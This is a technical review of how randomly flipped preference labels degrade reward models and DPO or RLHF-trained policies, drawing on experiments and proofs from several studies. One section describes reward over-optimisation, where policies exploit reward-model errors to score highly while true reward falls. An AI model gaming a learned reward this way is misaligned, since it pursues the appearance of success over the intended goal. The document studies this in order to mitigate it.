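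The line almost matches the flip formula. Substituting 89.8% for p gives 81.8%, 73.9%, 65.9% and 58.0% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A network would produce these figures if it copied the label of one similar training pair for each test pair, whether or not that label had been flipped. The data still contained enough information to do better, because a loss designed to resist flips reached 89.9%, 86.8% and 82.2% at the first three rates before dropping to 70.8% at 40%, which is the predicted shape. Long training on a small dataset can therefore make random flips much more harmful than the label count suggests.

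### From the reward to the policy

The KL penalty makes the size of the learned gaps matter. The best policy depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β, so dividing every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. A policy trained on a shrunken reward changes in the right direction, but not enough. For a true gap of 2, a flip rate of 25% has the same effect as raising β 2.5-fold.

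How much true reward the policy loses depends on β. The next table shows the improvement in true reward as a share of the improvement from clean labels. It assumes two answers that are equally likely at the start, a true reward gap of 2 and unlimited labels.

| Flip rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 31% | 91% |
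| 45% | 10% | 16% | 64% |

With β = 1, the share of the policy's improvement that is lost is proportional to the flip rate. With β = 0.1, which Nishimori and colleagues used for their language models, even a learned reward gap of 0.80 makes the policy choose the better answer almost every time, and shrinkage hardly matters until about 40% of labels are flipped. Flips do more harm when the two answers have similar true rewards. If the true gap is only 0.2, flipping 25% of labels removes about 40% of the improvement even at β = 0.1.

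The same figures apply to DPO. Liang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the preference implied by a DPO-trained policy follows the flip formula, so its distance from the correct preference grows in proportion to the flip rate. This result holds for each pair separately. When a prompt has three or more answers, DPO has the same problem as a reward model, because the gaps between its implicit rewards must also add up across pairs.

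A developer could partly compensate for shrinkage by lowering β, but no single value restores every reward gap because large gaps shrink more than small ones. Lowering β also amplifies errors in the learned reward. With a fixed number of labels, those errors grow relative to the signal as more labels are flipped, which favors a larger β.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all answers correctly, however small the gaps between their scores, the best policy under the KL penalty earns more true reward than the starting policy. The theorem otherwise assumes only that the starting policy gives every answer some chance and that the answers are not all equally good. It does not establish the size of the improvement, and it does not guarantee any improvement when the reward is fitted to too few labels, because the ranking may then be wrong.

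Without a KL penalty, uniformly shrinking the reward gaps does no harm, because the policy seeks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 2 points or by 0.3. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the same fact in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* to analyse biased human ratings in one-step decisions. As long as the bias keeps better actions above worse ones on average, enough data will still identify the best action.

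The harm then comes from estimation error. Suppose the limited supply of labels leaves each learned score off by about 0.3 in a random direction. That error is small compared with a gap of 2, but a flip rate of 40% shrinks the gap to 0.31. A policy that searches thousands of answers for the highest score will tend to find one with a large positive error. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread before training the agent, which reverses uniform shrinking but also magnifies the errors.

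In tasks with many steps, flipped labels can lead the agent to a worse choice even when the reward model ranks every individual step correctly, because the agent maximises total reward. Suppose an agent can take either one step worth 4 points or three steps worth 1 point each, and the reward model has learned the value of each step by comparing it with a step worth nothing. At a flip rate of 25%, the 4-point step has a learned value of 1.05 and each 1-point step has a learned value of 0.47, or 1.41 for all three. The agent therefore takes the three small steps and loses a point of true reward. Comparing longer clips would expose some of these mistakes.

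### A guarantee for short training runs

Most of the results above describe the end point of training with unlimited data, but developers usually fine-tune language models on a limited dataset and stop early. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li analyse this second case for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions.

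Im and Li simplify the task to a choice between two one-token responses, such as yes and no. Half the prompts call for one response and half for the other. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Im and Li assume that the arrows in each group scatter around a central direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. Their proof also assumes that only the model's last layer is trained, that labels are flipped independently at rate ε, and that training stops while the boundary between the two responses is still close to where the first update put it.

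The first update points along the difference between the average arrows of the two labelled groups. Random flips shorten that difference by the factor 1 − 2ε but, on average, don't turn it. Only its direction determines which response the model prefers for a new prompt, so flips alone do no damage. The danger is sampling error, which does turn it, and which matters more as the difference gets shorter. With N training examples, the theorem guarantees a very low error rate as long as:

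ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

Here γ measures how tightly each group clusters, and C depends on the angle between the groups and on how early training stops. More data and tighter clusters move the tolerable flip rate closer to 50%. Below that rate, the error is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the length of the list of numbers. Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly 50% at a flip rate of 50%, and that the curve of error against flip rate has no bend there, so accuracy falls in a nearly straight line as the flip rate approaches 50%.

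The theorem is better evidence about the shape of the decline than about any particular dataset. Its full conditions require the two groups to point more than 156 degrees apart, almost in opposite directions, but also cap that angle at a value that rises very slowly with N. If the theorem's logarithm is natural, both conditions can hold only when N exceeds about 26 billion examples, far more than any preference dataset contains.

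The predicted shape nevertheless appears in much smaller experiments. Im and Li first trained a linear model on artificial data with 512 dimensions and up to a few thousand examples, varying the flip rate from 0% to 50% and repeating each setting 100 times. With tight clusters or more examples, accuracy stayed nearly flat over a wide range of flip rates before falling, while with loose clusters it began to fall at a much lower flip rate.

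They then fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that Anthropic had written to test for particular attitudes. The average vectors for the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first attitude held up to a higher flip rate and then dropped more steeply near 50%, while accuracy on the second began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate. The pattern was similar for all three loss functions and across models. A version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions separated the statements most widely, and its accuracy held up best against flipped labels. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model separated them least, and its accuracy held up worst.

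The flat-then-steep curve evidently doesn't depend on the extreme geometry that the proof assumes. The arrows in Llama-3.1-8B are about 140 units long, so if the separations use the same scale, the two groups point only about 2 to 8 degrees apart. The experiments are still much easier than training a chatbot, because the responses are only a few tokens long and the researchers measured how often the model ranked the right response higher, not the quality of the text it generated.

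## How fast do language models degrade as more labels are flipped?

In the first controlled experiment on language models, flipped labels did modest damage up to a rate of about 30% and severe damage above 40%. The flip formula predicts a similar pattern. Most later experiments on newer models tested rates only up to 30%, and the most detailed of them found clear degradation well below that rate. Reward models appear to degrade much less than policies, but this is partly because of how researchers report reward model accuracy.

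### The first controlled curve

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and another to act as a helpful assistant. Each copy wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. Their 11-billion-parameter gold model ranked the two responses in each pair. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the rankings and trained each copy on the resulting data with DPO. To measure the effect, the gold model compared each copy's answers from before and after DPO. The researchers repeated each setting five to ten times.

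To put random flips, Bradley-Terry choices and noisy gold scores on the same scale, the researchers raised the temperature of the Bradley-Terry choices or the amount of noise in the gold scores until the target share of labels in a sample of 1,000 conflicted with the original gold scores. A noise rate of 20% in this study therefore means that 20% of all labels conflict with the true reward, and no others do.

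Up to a noise rate of 30%, each increase of ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policies still beat the policies they started from more than half the time on both tasks, but at 50% they lost more often than they won.

The three kinds of noise did about equal damage at equal rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters, not the type. This is a little surprising, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mainly on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the worse answer loses little true reward. One possible reason is that win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. The conclusion covers only these three kinds of noise, none of which depends on a feature such as response length.

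### Why the curve bends

The flip formula reproduces most of this shape. The gold model always prefers the response it scores higher, so before corruption the labels on each pair are unanimous. After random flips, a share 1 − ε of them favour the better answer, and the learned gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε) for every pair, however far apart the two answers really are. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.5. If a prompt has two answers that are equally likely at the start, and labels are unlimited, DPO then produces a policy that picks the better answer with probability:

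(1 − ε)² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

This is also the policy's win rate on the prompts where its answer differs from the starting model's.

| Flip rate | Predicted win rate | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | – |
| 10% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 94.1% | 4.7 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 9.6 |
| 40% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 19.2 |

When fewer than 30% of labels are flipped, the predicted losses stay under ten points per step, as they did in the experiment. Above 40%, the real policies lost somewhat more than predicted, probably because the data was limited and the number of labels needed for the same confidence rises steeply near 50%. The result at 50% also suggests limited data. Labels flipped at that rate carry no information, so an unlimited supply would leave the policy where it started, with a win rate of exactly one half. A win rate below one half means that the policy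 learned chance patterns in the labels, and arbitrary changes to a competent model tend to make it worse.

Gao and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising β and found no general benefit. On the summarisation task, it made some results worse under random and Bradley-Terry noise. The same two-answer calculation may explain this. With β = 1, the predicted win rate is 1 − ε, so a 30% flip rate gives a win rate of 70% instead of 84.5%. Flips weaken the learned preference, and a larger penalty makes the policy respond less to what remains of it. The researchers also increased dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, and performance fell significantly.

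### Removing the close calls

Filtering the data worked better, but only for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between a pair's gold scores into a confidence level, then discarded every pair below a threshold. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs, yet the policies improved on both tasks at every noise rate when the errors came from Bradley-Terry choices or noisy scores. These errors are concentrated in pairs with similar gold scores, so discarding those pairs lowers the error rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse.

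The filter did not help against random flips. These are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones, so the flip rate in the remaining data stayed the same at every threshold.

The confidence levels in this test came from the gold model, which a developer with real annotators does not have. The filter also evidently ignored which response the label favoured, because comparing each label with the gold scores would have caught every error, including the random ones. The experiment therefore tests whether noisy labels on close pairs are worth keeping, and shows that often they are not. It provides little evidence of how well a developer could find wrong labels with a confidence estimate learned from the same noisy data.

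### Newer models and an earlier decline

T5-Large is small and old, so later models may not follow the same curve. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) provide the most detailed recent figures in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback for two passes, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the policy did as well as the one trained on unflipped labels.

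Plain DPO scored 50.0%, 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%, with successive losses of 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 points. The last loss is the largest, but the evidence that the decline steepens is weak, and a straight line would fit the scores nearly as well as a curve. Luo and colleagues ran each setting three times, and judging by the spread of those runs, the extra loss in the last step is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

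These losses are larger than they look, because the model wins some comparisons even without preference training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), the source of Luo and colleagues' training recipe and evaluation code, tested the same starting model before any preference training. The model won 21.6% of comparisons against a DPO policy trained for one pass. If the baseline in Luo and colleagues' tests is also about 22%, flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels erased roughly 15%, 30% and 55% of the gain from preference training. This baseline is approximate because Luo and colleagues compared against a policy trained for two passes, which may be harder to beat.

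Shrunken reward gaps cannot explain a loss this large, because the two-answer calculation predicts almost no damage from a 30% flip rate at β = 0.01, the value Luo and colleagues used. Limited data is a likelier cause. By the sample-cost factor, their fewer than 20,000 labels, with 30% flipped, are equivalent to about 3,200 clean ones. The short training run may also matter. At the start of training, every label has about the same amount of influence on the policy's update, so each flipped label cancels a correct one, and with 30% flipped the net update is only 40% as strong. A policy trained for a fixed number of steps would then improve less, even if its updates were in the right direction.

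Unlike Gao and colleagues' labels, UltraFeedback's contain errors before any are flipped, so these policies were trained on a higher share of wrong labels than the nominal flip rate suggests.

Other tests also found that performance falls as more labels are flipped, but they give less evidence about the shape of the curve. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it tried got worse as the flip rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0% to 30%, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tested a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 10% and 20%. Neither paper tested flip rates above 40%, where the T5 policies lost most. Im and Li's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B reached 50% and showed the flat-then-steep pattern when the two groups of statements were well separated, but they measured ranking accuracy on very short responses. Evidence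 for the steep part of the curve therefore comes from theory, small policies and a simple task on an 8-billion-parameter model. For larger models that write full answers, these experiments cover only the lower part of the range. None of them uses a model above 8 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Are reward models "noise invariant"?

Reward models seem to tolerate flips much better. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in each of the four preference datasets they studied, then measured how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept on held-out pairs. They call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

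| Preference dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The percentages overstate the reward models' robustness, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would retain 71% of that peak. Retaining 78.9% would leave the model at 55% accuracy, with only about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing. Retaining 95% would leave it at 66.5%, with more than four-fifths of that advantage. The table therefore includes cases where the reward model was robust and, if peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was close to 70%, one where it lost most of its advantage over guessing.

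Llama 2 7B kept less of its accuracy than the two smaller models on all four datasets, and the gap was widest on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This may be because a larger model can memorise more of the flipped labels, but Shen and colleagues did not test this. The chat version of Llama 2 did better on those two datasets, but its developers had already tuned it with human feedback, partly on HH-RLHF, so it did not have to learn those preferences from the flipped labels alone.

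On RewardBench, accuracy in the chat and safety categories barely changed until 40% of labels were flipped. In reasoning and in a harder set of chat questions, most of the models started out too weak for flipped labels to have a visible effect, so stable scores there are not evidence of robustness.

The models' confidence was less robust to flipped labels than their accuracy. Predicted preferences moved towards 50% at lower flip rates on HH-RLHF and LMSYS Arena than on the other two datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have contained more errors to start with. "Noise tolerant" would be a fairer description than "noise invariant", and it would apply to the order of the scores, on some datasets, up to a flip rate of about 30%.

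Newer experiments give accuracies that can be compared directly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained standard Bradley-Terry reward models from two of Google's small Gemma models, with and without 25% of the labels flipped. The training data and the held-out pairs both came from the Unified-Feedback collection.

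| Starting model and number of labels | Held-out accuracy, original labels | Held-out accuracy, 25% flipped | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

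Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered held-out accuracy by two to three points, or roughly 8% to 15% of the advantage over guessing. For Gemma 2 2B, training on 400,000 labels with a quarter flipped produced the same held-out accuracy as training on 40,000 original ones. According to the sample-cost factor, those 400,000 labels should be equivalent to 100,000 clean ones, so they should have produced slightly higher accuracy than the 40,000 did. In all four rows, the flips did somewhat more harm than that factor implies.

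The largest drop, from 75.7% to 67.5% on RewardBench, comes mostly from the reasoning category, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.0%, barely above chance. With 400,000 labels, reasoning accuracy fell by less than two points, and for the older Gemma 2B it rose when labels were flipped. Such large changes in both directions suggest that results for single categories depend heavily on the particular run.

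Duan and colleagues built their own reward model to resist flipped labels. It represents each response by a set of features that can only add to the score, and training pushes most of them to zero, so the score depends on a few strong signals. At a 40% flip rate, it was up to 16.7% more accurate than the standard model and rivalled a standard model trained with 10% to 20% flipped. But much of that lead exists without any flips. With 40,000 labels, the Gemma 2B version led on held-out pairs by 5.4 points with the original labels and 5.8 points with a quarter flipped, so the two models lost accuracy at nearly the same rate. The researchers also trained their own model with a learning rate five times that of the standard one, which may explain part of the difference.

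### How accuracy can hold while the policy suffers

A three-point drop in the reward model's accuracy can lead to a much worse policy, because training pushes the policy towards the responses the reward model scores highest, including responses unlike any that annotators compared.

A model's ability to rank responses and its ability to write them sometimes decline together. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trained language models on labels whose chance of being flipped depended on the response pair, for example on response length. As the flip rate rose, DPO policies quickly got worse at both. However, DPO has no separate reward model, so both measurements describe the same network.

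How widely a reward model spreads its scores can affect how quickly a policy improves in training. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that, as this variance shrinks, the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

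In their main experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward for Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth used the true reward with the differences between scores shrunk, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The policy trained with this sixth model improved significantly more slowly in true reward than those trained with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Combining the two predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers designed to break the link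 with accuracy.

Flipped labels may slow training by lowering reward variance, but this is an inference, since no experiment described here measures reward variance at several flip rates. Flips shrink reward gaps, and smaller gaps mean lower variance. A flip rate of 25% halves small gaps and so cuts their variance to a quarter, which would multiply the minimum training time in the theorem by about 1.6. At 40% the factor would be about 2.9. The slowdown may not appear in practice. Razin and colleagues added no flips, and they rescaled every reward model to a common range before training, which would undo any uniform shrinking. Flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so rescaling might even leave the similar answers that a policy usually writes further apart than they were without flips. Errors learned from flipped labels also add variance that doesn't help the policy improve on the true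 reward.

### What optimisation pressure adds

Reward over-optimisation is a better-documented problem. As a policy trains against a learned reward, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then falls because the policy has found responses that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that this happens even when every training label is correct. Flipped labels give the reward model more errors for the policy to exploit.

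In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated that 2022 design with open models and added a version with 25% of the labels wrong. They chose that rate to resemble disagreement between human annotators. Judging by the agreement figures for real datasets, such disagreement probably overstates the error rate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had only 44 million.

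They optimized for the learned reward in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged but draws n responses to each prompt, with n as large as 12,500, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, updates the policy in small steps. Both methods favor responses with a high learned reward, even when their true reward is low.

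With PPO, a single reward model and 25% of labels wrong, the true reward eventually fell unless the KL penalty was as high as 0.2. That penalty prevented the fall but substantially reduced final performance. This fits Gao and colleagues' result with DPO. A strong penalty can keep a policy from changing much for the worse, but it equally limits improvements and does not correct the reward.

Coste and colleagues mainly tested ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores. One rule takes the lowest score, and another takes the average minus an amount that grows with the models' disagreement. With PPO, either rule needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, with no notable loss of performance.

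The ensemble results are also indirect evidence that wrong labels make a single reward model easier to exploit. Under best-of-n sampling, a plain average of the five scores avoided over-optimisation when all labels were correct but not when a quarter were wrong. Ensembles raised the final true reward over a single model by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with wrong ones. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the single model's baseline is lower with wrong labels. All five models were also trained on the same wrong labels, so an ensemble can only cancel errors that vary with the random seed. The main experiments tested only 0% and 25% wrong labels, so they show that errors matter under optimisation pressure but not how the harm changes with the error rate.

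Duan and colleagues' best-of-n test shows the same failure on ordinary data with no added flips. They drew up to 405 responses per prompt from Gemma 2 2B and used each of three reward models to select one. The standard reward model gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated those selections lowest. Their PPO experiments also used labels with no added flips, so neither test measures how added flips affect over-optimisation.

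Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that a KL penalty cannot rule out this kind of failure. They consider a prompt with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. The data covers the best answer well, but a poor answer appears in only one comparison. If the two rewards differ by 1, an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model still picks the poor answer 27% of the time, so the single comparison may favour it by chance. In some cases, DPO has at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, however strong the KL penalty (β) is. Staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent this when that model is already fairly likely to give the poor answer.

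Even when the starting model is already the best available, DPO makes it worse if a good answer appears rarely in the data and loses its few comparisons by chance. This again happens with a probability of at least about 10%, for every β.

Both proofs rely only on the chance errors that the Bradley-Terry model itself produces. Random flips make a single label more likely to favour the poor answer. At a flip rate of 25%, the chance rises from 27% to 38%. More comparisons of the same two answers would correct the mistake, but language models can write far more answers than annotators can compare. The theorems prove that such failures exist in a very small example, but they don't establish how often they occur in a real language model, which can also learn about a rare answer from similar ones.

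## Do harder tasks suffer more from conflicting labels?

The same flip rate does far more damage on some tasks than on others, but a task's difficulty does not reliably predict the damage. One small experiment tested this directly and found that harder tasks suffered more, but it relied on a single comparison. In larger studies of simulated robots and Atari games, the hardest tasks are not consistently the ones that suffer most, and the ranking of tasks by damage changes with the training method and the error rate.

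### A direct test on three small tasks

*The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Páez Franco, 2024), compares three simulated tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pendulum upright, in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft, and in Bipedal Walker it makes a two-legged robot walk in a straight line. Páez Franco ranked them in that order, from simplest to most complex, partly because the agent has more to observe in each successive task.

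Páez Franco had a scripted teacher compare clips using Bradley-Terry probabilities, then reversed each preference with probability 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100%. An ensemble of three reward models learned from the labels, and PPO trained the agent on the learned reward. Páez Franco tried both random selection, which picks pairs of clips uniformly, and active selection, which picks the pairs on which the learned rewards vary most, since labels on those should reduce the uncertainty fastest.

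Páez Franco ran each setting with three random seeds and used a permutation test to compare each agent with the one trained without added conflict. The test shuffles the scores between the two agents many times and counts how often the shuffled scores produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A p-value below 0.005 counted as significant.

Of the 30 comparisons, 29 gave p = 0.0001. The exception was Pendulum with active selection at 25% conflict, where the test found no evidence of harm (p = 0.476). Páez Franco concludes that a simple task can withstand a little conflict but more complex ones cannot. The thesis is inconsistent about this, describing rapid degradation "in simple environments" in the abstract and "particularly in complex tasks" in the discussion. In the abstract, "simple" may refer to all three tasks by comparison with Atari games, which Páez Franco lacked the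 computing power to test. A poster for the same project states more clearly that Pendulum tolerates 25% conflict, while performance on the other two tasks degrades rapidly.

The contrast between tasks depends entirely on that one exception. With random selection, 25% conflict significantly harmed the Pendulum agent too. The other p-values cannot rank the tasks, because 0.0001 is probably the smallest value the test could return, and a small loss and a huge one would both produce it. The test also treats the last 20 evaluation scores as independent observations, although they come from only three training runs. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test that compared whole runs could not have given a p-value below 0.05.

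Even the agents trained without added conflict performed poorly. With active selection, the Pendulum agent scored about −11,500 over episodes of 3,500 steps, or −3.3 a step. A pendulum balanced upright scores about 0 a step and one hanging motionless about −9.9, so this agent was far from mastering the task. On Lunar Lander, the equivalent agent scored −989, where 200 points in an ordinary episode counts as a solution. Páez Franco had to limit the number of labels for lack of time and hardware, but considered the results only slightly worse than training on the true reward. A weak agent's score has less room to fall when labels are bad, which may be why the Pendulum agent seemed unharmed.

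The three tasks also differed in several settings that have nothing to do with how hard they are.

| | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the state | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Preference labels | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Temperature of the teacher's choices | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Weight the teacher gives each step, relative to the one before | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Discount factor in policy training | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
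| p-value at 25% conflict, active selection | 0.476 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| p-value at 25% conflict, random selection | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The most troubling difference between the tasks is how the teacher weighted the steps of each clip. Every step counted equally in Pendulum, but in Lunar Lander the weights shrank so quickly that the first 45 steps of a 97-step clip carried about 90% of the total. The teacher could therefore prefer a clip that began well and ended in a crash. As a result, some labels in the two harder tasks conflicted with the true reward before the experiment reversed any. A higher temperature also makes a teacher's choices more random, by an amount that depends on the scale of each task's rewards.

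The choice of conflict levels causes two further problems. The experiment has no levels between 0% and 25%, so it cannot show where the decline begins on any task. And according to the flip formula, levels above 50% train the reward model toward the opposite goal, most clearly at 100%, so they differ from the lower levels in more than severity.

This also changes how to interpret the thesis's finding that random selection handles conflict better than active selection on complex tasks. On Lunar Lander, scores fell to about −18,000 with random selection and −30,000 with active selection. On Bipedal Walker, the evidence comes from the agent trained at 75%. But a very low score when most labels are reversed can mean the reward model has learned the reversed goal well. Active selection also did better with no added conflict, so it may learn faster whichever goal the labels describe. The variation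 between runs with active selection fits this explanation, since it was largest near 50% and small at 0% and 100%.

### Which tasks suffer most in larger studies?

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful figures for comparing tasks. It tests a method that filters out suspect labels, and also reports results for PEBBLE, an agent trained without this filter. PEBBLE first explores without any reward, so that the teacher has varied behaviour to compare, and then alternates between learning the reward and learning to maximise it.

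In Walker and Quadruped, simulated robots with two and four legs learn to walk, and the maximum return is 1,000. In Button Press and Hammer, a robotic arm presses a button or hammers in a screw, and the score is the success rate. A scripted teacher reversed a fixed share of otherwise correct labels. The number of labels for each task did not change as the error rate rose.

| Task | Labels | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | Share of error-free score kept at 20% |
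|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 56% |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 28% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% | 53% |

If we measure difficulty by the score with correct labels, Button Press is the easiest of these tasks and Hammer the hardest. But at a 20% error rate, Button Press lost the largest share of its score, while Hammer lost little, about the same as Walker. Which tasks lose the most also depends on the error rate. At 10%, Button Press lost very little, while Quadruped lost more than half its return.

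The Hammer figures are the least reliable. With correct labels, the success rate had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points over five runs, so some runs nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. The average could easily be off by 20 points. For Quadruped, the table probably understates the damage. Several methods had returns of about 120 at a 30% error rate, which may be close to what an agent gets without learning anything useful.

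Which task appears most sensitive to label errors depends on the training method. Cheng and colleagues also tested MRN, which adjusts its reward model partly according to how well that model helps the agent estimate future reward. The next table compares each agent's score without label errors to its average score over five error rates from 10% to 30%. The averages are slightly inflated because Cheng and colleagues supplied extra labels at error rates of 20% and above.

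| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | PEBBLE, with errors | Share kept | MRN, no errors | MRN, with errors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 692 | 79% | 914 | 537 | 59% |
| Quadruped | 620 | 209 | 34% | 683 | 140 | 20% |
| Button Press | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 43% | 43% |
| Hammer | 37% | 26% | 70% | 67% | 6% | 9% |

Hammer is one of the more robust tasks with PEBBLE but by far the most fragile with MRN, even though MRN did better than PEBBLE on it when every label was correct. SURF and RUNE, two other agents designed to need fewer labels, also did worse than PEBBLE on all the averages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that methods built to extract more from each label rely too heavily on that label being right.

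Lee and colleagues' earlier results in *B-Pref* are consistent with this but less detailed. With 10% of labels wrong, PEBBLE and a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method both often did poorly on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps a ball into a hole. On Quadruped, which Lee and colleagues describe as hard, the teachers that skipped weak pairs or recorded ties trained better agents than the teacher that always named the right winner. Cheng and colleagues found the same with PEBBLE, which reached 776 and 743 with those two teachers and 620 with perfect labels. Results on Quadruped therefore depend on how a teacher handles close calls, even when no label is wrong.

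Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that their human annotators mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. They then had a scripted teacher make mistakes at various rates in all nine games. Error rates of 5–10% had only a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms and scores only rarely, such as by picking up a key. This is the clearest case of label errors doing the most harm in a notoriously hard task. But Hero and Private Eye, also chosen because they are hard to explore, did not stand out in the same way.

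### Too few labels for the task

The simplest explanation for the differences is that some tasks have more labels than they need. Flipping labels multiplies the number needed by the same factor on every task, so only an agent that started with a surplus can still have enough.

A surplus of labels would explain why *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found its agent relatively robust to flipped labels. The agent learns a separate reward from each of two teachers with conflicting goals, one preferring speed and the other preferring to save energy. The noise test flipped up to 15% of the labels on a simulated running task called MO-Cheetah. The agent had 3,900 labels from each teacher, which at a 15% flip rate are worth about 1,900 clean ones. In another test on the same task, 260 labels from each teacher were enough to learn adequate behaviour, so the agent could lose half the information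 in its labels and still have about seven times what it needed. The noise test used only this task, so it doesn't show whether the agent would be as robust on the paper's harder or easier tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also trained PEBBLE with twice as many labels, which allows a stricter check. The next table uses the sample-cost factor to convert each set of labels into an equivalent number of clean ones, and sorts the rows by that number, from most to fewest. If only the amount of information mattered, the scores would fall steadily down each column.

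| Labels | Walker: clean equivalent and return | Quadruped: clean equivalent and return | Button Press: clean equivalent and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard number, none wrong | 500: 877 | 2,000: 620 | 10,000: 100% |
| Twice as many, 20% wrong | 360: 656 | 1,440: 212 | 7,200: 26% |
| Standard number, 10% wrong | 320: 749 | 1,280: 292 | 6,400: 93% |
| Standard number, 20% wrong | 180: 490 | 720: 171 | 3,600: 22% |
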